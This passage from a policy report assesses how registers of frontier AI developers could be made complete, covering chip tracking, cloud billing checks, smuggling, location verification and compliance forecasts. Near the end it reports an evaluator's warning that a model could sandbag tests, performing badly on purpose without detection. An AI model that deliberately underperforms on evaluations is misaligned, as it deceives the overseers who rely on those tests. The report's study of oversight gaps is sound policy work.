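| Sale | Chip designer | Serial number and first buyer | Final user, if the buyer is a server maker or distributor |
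| Resale | Seller and buyer | New owner | Where the chip goes next |
| Installation | Data-centre operator | Address and number of chips | Customers' work, if it rents out space |
| Cloud rental | Cloud company | Account holder, chips and hours used | Who is behind the account, and what the chips compute |
| Training run | Developer | Model and total training compute | Very little |

Resale is the weakest step, because the buyer and seller may be the only people who know about it. The seller could remain responsible for a chip until the buyer confirms receipt, as with cars in some places. An honest seller would then want to report the sale, and if a chip vanished, investigators could start with its last registered owner.

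A cloud company can notice a very large run without reading the customer's code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the legal threshold. If the threshold is 10^26 operations, a run that reaches it takes about 69 million chip-hours at the H100 speed assumed earlier, so a warning set at half the threshold would go off at about 35 million.

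### Data-centre reporting

Many data centre operators did not file a report the EU requires, even though large buildings are easy to see. Since 2024 the EU has required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year. Operators file with their national government, which passes the data to the European Commission, as the Green Web Foundation explains. About 770 facilities reported in the first round, roughly 36% of the 2,000 or more that should have, according to IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*.

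National governments caused part of the shortfall. *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention* (Dietrich, 2025) found that most countries had not finished the first round of reporting by the end of January 2025, four and a half months after the deadline. Twenty-one had not passed the legislation needed for reporting. Three had not named the representative who starts the process, so their operators could not file at all. According to the industry association EUDCA, the duty to report applied even where national law was missing, so some operators were in breach with no way to comply.

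Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* reports that many operators lacked sufficient or accurate data. The Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'* quotes an Irish government statement that no member state could supply full information.

It is unclear how many facilities responded in the later rounds, which closed in May 2025 and May 2026. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) reports that worries about confidentiality compromised the second round. Operators also had reason to expect the state to make further use of their data, because the European Commission planned to follow the reporting scheme with energy ratings for data centres and work on minimum performance standards.

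The 36% may understate how much of the industry the EU has data on, because large sites account for more of the industry than small ones. The European Commission (2025) estimated that EU data centres used 70 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. If the 770 facilities used an average of 50 gigawatt-hours each (an invented figure), they used about 55% of that total. A chip register should publish the share of computing power it covers as well as the number of sites.

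The Commission would learn little about AI even from a complete set of these reports, because they mainly cover energy and water. They include some data on computing equipment, but EUDCA notes that from 2025 these data were compulsory only for equipment installed after 6 June 2024. Adding the number of AI chips and the name of their owner would turn the reports into a basic hardware register, but the Commission would first have to get the operators that have not filed to do so.

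American states have begun to collect similar data. A New Jersey law requires data centre operators to tell the state's utilities board twice a year how much energy they use, how much of it goes to cooling and computing equipment, and where they get their water and backup power (Nieto-Munoz, 2026, *New NJ law requires data centers to report water and energy use*).

New York may not have a comparable rule. In *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York*, Hallum (2026) wrote that the governor's announcement of 21 September imposed transparency and incident-reporting requirements on "data center developers and operators". But Spangler's report on the same event lists only the RAISE Act's duties on developers of AI models. The most likely explanation is confusion between the two kinds of developer. In *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't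 Go Far Enough*, Dalban (2026) reported that a separate bill with strict rules for data centres was on its way to the governor in early December.

A state's list of data centres would miss most of the hardware behind the models covered by its law. New York's law covers a Californian company whose model New Yorkers can use, and the company may have trained it in Texas. A hardware register therefore needs to be at least national.

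President Biden's 2023 order required owners of computing clusters nationwide to report them, but only if the cluster's peak speed exceeded 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. A cluster half that size could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in two months. Its owner would not have had to report it, so the government would have learned of the run only from the developer.

### Smuggled chips

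The smuggling of AI chips into China despite American export controls gives some idea of how many chips people would deliberately hide from a register. The best-known estimate is in a 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is very wide because nobody counts smuggled chips, so they worked from reported cases and other indirect evidence.

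In July 2025, the *Financial Times* concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months. At an assumed price of $50,000 a chip, including a share of the server, that is 20,000 chips, or a rate of 80,000 a year. This is a minimum for a different year, but it makes the think tank's median look plausible and its lower figure look too small.

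In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. This and other criminal cases since May 2025 make it hard to accept the statement Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made that month that there was no evidence of any diversion. Nvidia has an interest in playing smuggling down, because stricter checks could reduce its sales.

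If the world's chip makers sold 3 million AI chips in 2024 (a rough assumption), 140,000 smuggled chips would be about 5% of them. A register that covered the other 95% would still miss enough chips to perform 10^26 operations in about three weeks, if the missing chips were all as fast as an H100 and in one place. In practice, smugglers sell them in small lots to many buyers, which would make a frontier training run on smuggled chips much harder to organise.

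Smuggling could also fall without better enforcement. In December 2025 President Trump said the United States would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, which legalised part of the trade smugglers had been supplying.

### Identifying cloud customers

A developer that can rent chips doesn't need to own or smuggle them. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, which held data for training a model on rented servers there. A register of chips could correctly list the location and owner of those servers without recording who was using them.

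In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Public comments closed that April, and no final rule appears to have followed.

The proposal's duty to report training runs came from President Biden's order, which is no longer in force. Its duty to identify customers came from an order that Trump signed the day before he left office in January 2021, so the department could still finish that part of the proposal. A bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 would extend export controls to chips that foreigners use remotely, but it doesn't appear to have become law.

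The Biden order told the Commerce Department to propose rules for cloud companies. Without a final rule, those companies never had to file anything, so there is no compliance rate to learn from. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives the order too much credit by treating it as a precedent showing that reporting by cloud companies is practical.

The proposal would also have been a poor fit for a register of AI models, because it covered only foreign customers, and most of the companies that New York wants to register are American. Checking all very large customers, American or foreign, would cost little, because a cloud company normally knows who they are already from negotiating contracts and collecting payment. It would be harder to establish who controls a customer, since a developer could rent through a new subsidiary or a reseller. The cloud company would have to ask about owners,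 as banks do.

### Checking a developer's figures

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom can't independently verify reported training compute or confirm that developers have disclosed every relevant run. Hardware records could help with both problems because they set an upper limit on how much computation a developer can have done, which is the total if every chip had run at its peak speed for every hour recorded.

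An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. A customer that rented 20 million chip-hours therefore can't have performed more than about 7.2 × 10^25 operations, and an official could rule out a run of 10^26 on those chips. If the customer used less precise 8-bit numbers, as some developers now do, the maximum doubles to about 1.4 × 10^26, and the official couldn't rule out such a run.

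Records can also show whether a developer's claims agree with each other. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The model's size and training data imply 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so each chip averaged about 330 trillion operations a second, which is a third of its 16-bit peak and a normal rate. If DeepSeek had reported 10 million chip-hours, the rate would have been only 9% of the peak, and an investigator would have had reason to ask what else the chips were doing. However, DeepSeek supplied both the chip-hours and the model details, and the check is independent only if someone else, such as a cloud company, supplies the hours.

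The same chips are used to train models and to answer users' questions, so a high total doesn't prove that a large training run took place. Software can try to distinguish the two uses from patterns in power use, network traffic and memory. In tests on data from a university's computing centre, such software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 large customers, 50 of whom are training models, and the software is right 95% of the time about both groups. It will flag about 48 customers who are training models and another 48 who aren't. That is accurate enough for deciding which customers to question, but nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work.

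### Which checks exist today

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* grades 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table shows those most relevant to a register.

| Check | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Available now | Miss privately owned chips and other cloud companies |
| Electricity metering | Available now | Can't tell AI training from climate modelling |
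| Inspecting a site | Available now | Needs many trained staff |
| Register of chips | Near-term | Depends on reports of resale |
| Location by signal delay | Near-term, in software | Shows where a chip is, not what it does |
| Secure hardware that certifies a whole training run | Needs research | Doesn't yet work across thousands of chips |
| Tamper-resistant operation counters | Needs new hardware | Years from wide use |

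Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters that track operations, but the company designed them for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's built-in software. The review cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chip makers began in January 2027, an authority could start relying on the secure counters between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Any register that opens before then will have to use records and inspections.

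Inspectors can check fairly few chips if they choose them at random. Suppose a company has registered 10,000 chips at a site and has secretly sold 1% of them. Checking 300 serial numbers gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one chip missing. A sample of 300 would work about as well for 100,000 chips, because the chance of detection depends on the share that is missing and hardly at all on the total. Inspectors should read the serial number electronically from the chip itself, since a label is easy to move.

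Belfield describes a remote check in which an auditor could send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported run. The check shows the auditor whether a chip is in use without revealing what it is working on. A broken or stored chip wouldn't answer either, so someone would have to inspect it in person.

Location checks use a similar exchange. A trusted server sends a challenge that only the chip's secret key can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so

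distance ≤ speed of light × reply time / 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it is no more than 450 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, because a signal would need at least 17 milliseconds to get there and back. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip could be far away or the network could be congested. The review cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

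Congress has considered making such checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House has a companion bill. The Act would require location verification on advanced chips before export and make exporters tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had been diverted. Neither version appears to have become law by early December 2026. Nvidia has built location software that customers can choose to install, according to a December 2025 Reuters report, but smugglers presumably won't install it.

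Some legislators want to limit computing power before they have a way to measure it. The RAISE Act 2.0, a bill introduced in New York in October 2026, would let the state restrict the computing resources that developers use for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that the bill would also require state-licensed examiners to assess developers' safety practices. If the examiners could see chip-hours and cloud bills, the state could check whether a developer had kept to its limit instead of relying on the developer's own account.

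### Old chips, foreign sites and divided runs

An authority can't add a tamper-resistant counter to chips that companies have already bought, such as H100s, which have been on sale since 2022. It can still register them, starting with the makers' sales records. It would ask each first buyer where the chips are now, and a buyer that had resold them lawfully could name the next owner. The authority couldn't trace chips any further if somebody had dissolved a company or lied, but it would at least know how many it had lost track of.

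A national authority can't inspect sites abroad or demand their records, but the United States has some influence over them through companies that need its chips. Belfield proposes letting companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight, which would make the chip makers gatekeepers. That could work while buyers have no good alternative, but it would also give buyers another reason to choose Chinese chip makers. Similarly, a foreign customer who disliked an identity check could move to a cloud company outside American control.

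Developers can also divide a run among several cloud companies. If a developer split 69 million chip-hours equally among four companies, each would see about 17 million, half the warning level described earlier. People usually discuss this as a problem of training on distant computers at once, which is technically difficult. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way over ordinary internet connections. Even with 15 trillion tokens, training a model of that size would use less than a tenth of the compute set as the EU's threshold.

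A developer can divide a run much more easily by training for a month with one cloud company, then copying the saved model to another and continuing there. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the files needed to resume training come to a few terabytes, which a fast connection can transfer in hours. This requires no new method, and each company would see only its own part of the run.

An authority could counter this by collecting totals from all the cloud companies and setting a much lower reporting threshold. Suppose each company had to name every customer that used more than 5 million H100-hours in a year, which would cost about $10 million at $2 an hour. A developer would then need at least 14 cloud companies to hide a run of 10^26 operations completed within a year. If the companies also reported smaller customers, the developer would have to use a different name with each one. The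 rule would not cover a developer that trained on its own chips, as several of the largest do, so the authority would still need reports from data centre owners.

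## A forecast of coverage and the features that would raise it

New York will probably register most of the large AI companies its law covers, while the EU will find it harder to get notice of every model. The forecasts below are original estimates based on comparisons with the gun, tax, business and AI rules already described. They are for the end of 2027, a year after New York's deadline. Each range should have about an 80% chance of containing the true compliance rate.

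The forecasts assume that the duty to register will still be in force. The FRONTIER Act, which could displace New York's register, lapses unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats have won both chambers of the next Congress, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), and they may be less willing to override a law signed by a Democratic governor. There is perhaps a 15% chance that Congress will displace the register or a court will suspend it before the end of 2027, but most large developers would probably have filed by then.

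### Six groups of developers

| Group | Closest comparison | Estimated compliance rate | What would move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Western firms with local customers | California's safety frameworks | New York 85–100%; EU 75–95% of models | A joint lawsuit |
| Chinese open-weight developers | Their absence from the EU's voluntary codes | New York 20–60%; EU 30–70% of models | Demands from European customers, or orders from Beijing |
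| Smaller firms near the threshold | US toxics inventory (two-thirds at most); EU data centres (36%) | EU 35–65% of models | Letters addressed to them by name |
| Firms that modify others' models | New York City's law on hiring software | 10–50% | A clear rule on whose compute counts |
| State and military projects | British government departments (about 45%) | 30–70% of the few that the law binds | A separate, secret register |
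| Developers that mean to hide | American gun registers (0.6% to 12.5%) | 0–10% | Reports from cloud companies and chip sellers |

Large Western companies can't skip registration unnoticed, and New York's law requires little of them. All six companies that California's law was thought to cover had published some kind of safety framework. The central estimate is that 95% of such companies will register in New York, and if eight must do so, the range allows for one refusal. A lawsuit by several of them would be a reason to lower the forecast, but a rate of 75% on 1 January would not, because some may register late, just as OpenAI was late with its Californian framework.

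The same companies have to notify the EU of each model, which gives them more chances to leave something out. OpenAI had published its framework, but it left the risk tiers it had promised out of three safety reports in a row. Companies may also believe an in-house model is exempt when the Commission disagrees.

Chinese open-weight developers are the hardest to forecast. They publish their models, so detection isn't a problem, but the EU may struggle to fine a company with no assets in Europe. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (August 2026) reported that about 190 organisations had signed an EU code on labelling AI-generated content, including OpenAI, Google and Meta but none of the Chinese model developers. The code is voluntary, so not signing it doesn't show that a company would ignore a legal duty.

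Huxiu suggests that Chinese developers face conflicting pressure from two governments, since embracing European rules could lead China to restrict sending frontier models abroad. Stan (2026) reports in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that China's internet regulator is also investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic. A company under such an investigation might hesitate to send technical evidence about its models to Brussels.

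European customers could raise the notification rate. Huxiu reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its software for managing product designs, and a customer that large could insist that Alibaba notify the Commission. Information requests from the EU could also raise the rate, because a developer that must answer one has little to gain by not notifying. Huxiu also reports that the first requests went to providers in several regions, though the Commission hasn't said whether any were Chinese.

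Smaller firms are more likely to overlook the duty. In September, the Spanish site TIC's en la Web reported in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that some of the EU's requests were aimed especially at providers that had skipped voluntary talks or had not published the required summary of their training data. Providers that don't publish a summary, even though anyone can check whether it is online, may be no more careful about a notification that the public can't check.

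The law may not bind any of the firms that modify other companies' models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises that New York's law leaves out companies that only use, host or build applications on someone else's model. It is less clear whether the law covers a large company that trains the model further. In the EU, a firm that modifies a model has to compare the compute it used with a third of the original developer's, and it may not know the developer's figure. The low forecast assumes that many firms will never make this comparison, just as some New York City employers may have decided for themselves that the hiring law didn't apply to them.

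Most state projects have no duty to register. A government laboratory has no revenue and so falls outside New York's law, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A contractor that builds a model for an army may have to register as a company in New York, but its filing needn't mention the model. Compliance in this group could therefore be perfect even if almost none of the projects appear in the register.

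A developer that wants to hide a dangerous model might still register, because the easiest way to conceal the model may be to file properly for the company and omit it, as Danish taxpayers reported their salaries but left out some of their other income. The 0–10% in the table is for the secret models, and no authority will be able to measure it directly.

### What the groups add up to

Suppose New York's law covers ten companies, eight Western and two Chinese. If each Western company has a 95% chance of registering and each Chinese company has a 40% chance, the expected number of registrations is 8 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.40 = 8.4, or 84% of the companies covered. The number of Chinese companies covered is uncertain because it depends on how much compute they have used and whether they make their models available in New York. If the law covers none, the forecast is 95%.

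The EU forecast depends on the mix of models. The table below assumes an invented but plausible mix of 100 models that providers must notify, and uses the midpoint of each range.

| Group | Models | Expected rate | Expected notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Western firms | 55 | 85% | 46.8 |
| Chinese open-weight developers | 25 | 50% | 12.5 |
| Smaller firms | 15 | 50% | 7.5 |
| Modifiers | 5 | 30% | 1.5 |
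| Total | 100 | 68% | 68.3 |

The EU's compliance rate would therefore be about two-thirds. The table leaves out secret models, which would lower the rate by an unknown amount. New York's public list will make it fairly easy to test the forecast for that state in January, at least for well-known companies. Nobody outside the Commission can test the forecast for the EU until the Commission publishes how many models providers have reported.

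### Counting developers or counting compute

A register can look nearly complete when measured by training compute but badly incomplete when measured by number of developers. Suppose ten large developers hold 95% of all training compute and all register, while forty small developers share the remaining 5% equally and half register. The register then covers 30 of the 50 developers (60%) but 97.5% of compute (95% + 2.5%).

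Both percentages come from the same formula:

coverage = total weight of registered developers / total weight of all developers

Coverage by developer counts every developer equally, while coverage by compute weights each one by its compute. If one large developer refused to register, coverage by developer would fall from 60% to 58%, but coverage by compute would fall from 97.5% to 88%. If instead the twenty registered small developers dropped out, coverage by developer would fall to 20%, but coverage by compute would still be 95%.

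Coverage by developer is the better measure for an official who needs someone to call in an emergency, because an accident at a small company requires a contact too. It also better indicates how many letters the office still has to send. Coverage by compute is more useful to a government that wants to forecast how quickly the most advanced models will improve or how much electricity training will need. An authority could easily publish both.

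Coverage by compute also depends on whose compute a rule applies to. The United States hosts roughly 75% of the world's AI computing power and Europe only 5–6%, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. A perfect register of chips in Europe would therefore cover at most 6% of the world total. The EU's duty to notify can cover much more because it applies to models sold in Europe, wherever the developer trained them.

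Neither measure helps much if most of the danger comes from unregistered developers. In the example, 20 of the 50 developers are unregistered. If all 50 are equally likely to cause the next disaster, the chance that an unregistered one will do so is 40%. If the risk is proportional to compute, the chance is only 2.5%. But if each unregistered developer is ten times as likely to cause a disaster as each registered one, the chance is 200 / 230, or 87%. The correct measure would weight each developer by how dangerous it is, but the authority can't estimate that for developers it doesn't know about.

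A small share of compute is not a reliable sign of safety either. Each large developer in the example has 76 times as much compute as each small one. If the compute needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, a small developer could match a large one's current model in a little over four years without buying more chips. Training on a stronger model's answers could shorten that time.

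Zhipu, a Chinese company on an American trade blacklist, may already be a case of this. According to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, an American AI developer found in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. It did so about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. American developers have a commercial interest in such warnings, but the US standards agency also called the model the most capable open-weight model so far at cyberattacks. The blacklist limits Zhipu's access to American chips, so a measure based on compute might give the company little weight.

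### Nine features ranked by evidence

The table ranks the features by how well studies or past registers support them, from strongest to weakest, rather than by how much good they could do. The dollar figures are the rough guesses used earlier.

| Feature | Main evidence | Cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Third-party reports | Danes evaded tax on 0.3% of income that others reported and about 40% of the rest | Low for cloud companies, higher for tracking resold chips | Customers may move to foreign clouds |
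| 2. Gatekeepers | 84% of American men registered for the draft with no recent prosecutions | Almost nothing for government purchasing, about $5 million a year if 100,000 businesses check | No influence on models used only in-house |
| 3. List built before the deadline | High response in Brazil; 1,000 more chemical sites found | About $0.2 million a year | Finds mainly companies that are already known |
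| 4. Low filing burden | Errors in about 90% of Canadian gun forms | Saves money | A short form tells the state little |
| 5. Single first window | Theory and mixed evidence from tax amnesties | Almost nothing | Harsh on honest latecomers |
| 6. Penalties scaled to revenue | Becker's model, with little direct evidence on registers | About $1.5 million for a contested case | Useless when detection is unlikely |
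| 7. Confidentiality | Leaks of gun records; worries among data-centre operators | Secure storage and staff checks | Hides gaps from the public |
| 8. Threshold revision | Compute trends; no evidence on compliance | A new law or rule each time | Invites lobbying |
| 9. Mutual recognition | Untested for AI | Years of negotiation | Developers may file wherever rules are weakest |

Third-party reports come first because the evidence for them comes from Danish auditors who checked a random sample, whereas most of the other evidence compares places or years that differed in many ways. The reports would help most with smaller firms. At the speed assumed earlier, reaching the EU's threshold takes about 6.9 million H100-hours. Under the 5-million-hour reporting rule suggested for cloud companies, a provider would therefore report anyone who completed such a run entirely on its service within a year,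 and the Commission could then write to each of those customers.

If those letters raised the smaller firms' rate from 50% to 80%, the EU's overall rate would rise from 68% to 73%. The same improvement among Chinese developers would raise the overall rate to 76%, but letters are less likely to achieve that because these developers already know about the law and the Commission already knows about their models.

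Gatekeepers are a better way to influence them, provided that customers know which model they are using. The House committees found that much American use of Chinese open-weight models is hard to track, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product. Customers who don't know which model a product contains can't check whether that model is registered. Governments could start by asking their own suppliers to name the original model behind each product, which would help security even without a register.

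New York has not yet named the companies it expects to register. Neither the law nor the state's announcement identifies any, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The office may have a private list, and it could still write to every company on it before 1 January. Publishing the names before then would put more pressure on the companies, but any company wrongly included could fairly complain. Private letters would avoid that problem and cost almost nothing to send.

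### Short forms and private records

McKernon and colleagues say that a register should be minimal, but they list eleven kinds of information, including training data, hardware, security and test results, and would have developers confirm or update their entries twice a year. New York asks for none of those details and requires renewal only every two years. Officials would learn much more from the longer form, and developers already have most of the information. But developers would also have more to get wrong and more to keep secret, so the longer form is better suited to the later, technical stage of filing suggested above.

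The one-page declaration suggested earlier for exempt developers would help officials as well as customers. The EU has debated a similar requirement for its database of high-risk AI systems. According to Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, the Commission proposed dropping the rule that providers must register even if they have judged their own system not to be high-risk, while the Parliament and national governments wanted to keep it. Without such a rule, an authority has the same problem New York City had with its hiring law. Because the declaration would create paperwork for exempt companies, only those fairly close to the threshold should have to file it.

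Confidentiality gives developers less to lose by registering, but it also makes unregistered developers harder to notice. McKernon and colleagues would keep nearly everything secret and let the public look up only whether a particular model is registered. A customer who knows a model's name could check it, but a journalist would have to guess which names to try. McKernon and colleagues point out that the locations of data centres and the results of dangerous-capability tests could help saboteurs or criminals. Those details should stay private, but they are no reason to hide the names of well-known developers. New York publishes its list of developers but exempts their incident reports from public-records law. A similar division seems sensible for a register, whether or not incident reports should be exempt.

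### Deadlines and penalties

The evidence for a single first window, with a modest discount for latecomers, is about people with hidden bank accounts, who may behave differently from AI companies.

Penalties rank lower than many legislators might expect, because the American chemical and draft registers worked with very few fines or prosecutions. The largest AI companies are easy to detect, so a bigger fine would at least matter to them. Authorities have collected very large sums under other laws. McKernon and colleagues cite a €1.2 billion fine on Meta in 2023, about 2% of its turnover, for breaking EU data protection rules. This example shows that a government can punish a large company in proportion to its size, but it doesn't show that such fines lead companies to register.

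Scaling penalties by revenue is fairer than setting a high flat rate. A bill introduced in the US Senate in September would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). At that rate, one violation lasting a year would bring about $91 million in penalties, which is 18% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million but less than 0.2% for one that earns $50 billion.

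*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman publicly mentioned the EU's power to recall models in extreme cases. The threat is weaker for a company that gives its model away, because a recall can't remove the copies people have downloaded.

### Thresholds and borders

There is almost no evidence that revising the threshold would raise compliance, but it could do more for coverage than anything else in the ranking because it determines which developers must register. A revision can also reduce coverage. According to JD Supra, New York's original law covered distilled models, which are trained on a larger model's answers, if the compute cost more than $5 million. The current definition relies on the 10^26 threshold. Restoring the distillation clause would cover some small but capable models, though officials might struggle to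 prove where a model's training answers came from.

Mutual recognition would let a developer file once and have several governments accept the filing. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, described in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), share many requirements. CSIS found that American and European rules broadly agree on what developers should do, but not on which developers and models the rules should cover. A New York filing describes the company and lacks the information about models that the EU needs. Governments would have to agree on a common form before they could recognise each other's filings.

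Sharing information is a more modest goal. Narayan's proposal for American states to exchange safety reports could extend to registrations, provided that one state's weak security didn't expose everyone's records. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland, Norway and 20 other countries have backed an international body to monitor AI safety, but that the American government opposes international regulation. A government can use some foreign records without any agreement. European officials could, for example, check China's public list of filed AI services for developers they have missed. The list doesn't give training compute, so officials would have to question those developers to find out whether any had broken the law.

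### Whether a light register is enough

A register could follow most of this advice and still contain false information. People who favor a light register think it is worth having anyway. McKernon and colleagues argue that governments currently depend on information that developers volunteer, and that a register would give governments basic facts, someone to hold responsible and a chance to build expertise. They would not require any particular safety test for registration, because they think the available tests are not yet good enough.

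Starting with a register that doesn't require audits may also be easier politically. New York's first bill required outside evaluations of developers, and California added a similar requirement to its bill in July 2025, but neither survived in the final law, CSIS reports. If a register with audits were twice as useful as one without them but only a third as likely to pass, the one without audits would have the higher expected value. But Illinois passed a law that requires outside audits, so legislators elsewhere may not have to choose between requiring audits and passing a bill.

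Critics worry that officials and the public will assume the industry is safe because the register is complete. In November, an open letter from several campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, warned that the EU's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The letter, which Uuk summarises, calls on the EU to develop its own ways to check claims about compute and test results. The AI Office seems to have had a related problem with its first cases. According to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the office asked the two companies for more information because the documents they had volunteered about their agents' attacks were insufficient.

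*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) takes a position between the two. It treats registration and reporting as one of at least three things that regulation needs, along with safety standards and a way to enforce them. On this view, a register is useful because a regulator can use it to see where to apply the other two, but it is not enough on its own.

Audits can give false assurance too. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, notes that outside evaluators usually interact with a model only as a customer would and can't examine its internal workings. When the evaluator METR tested OpenAI's o3, it warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have performed badly on purpose without the testers noticing. An auditor with that little access might approve a dangerous model, and the public would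 probably trust the auditor's approval more than an entry in a register. An audit requirement should therefore specify what auditors can see.

The case for a light register is stronger, mainly because it would cost little. Receiving filings and looking for missing developers might cost $0.4 million a year in New York, and the state would learn whom to call after an accident. False assurance is a real danger, but it is easier to reduce than the danger of knowing nothing. McKernon and colleagues suggest a logo that developers could show their customers. Many people would take the logo for a safety certificate, so it would be a mistake unless the office running the register checked more than New York's does. The public list should state that the office has not tested any developer's models. If a register collects facts about models, random checks would reduce the danger further, because developers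 would not know in advance which entries the office would check.
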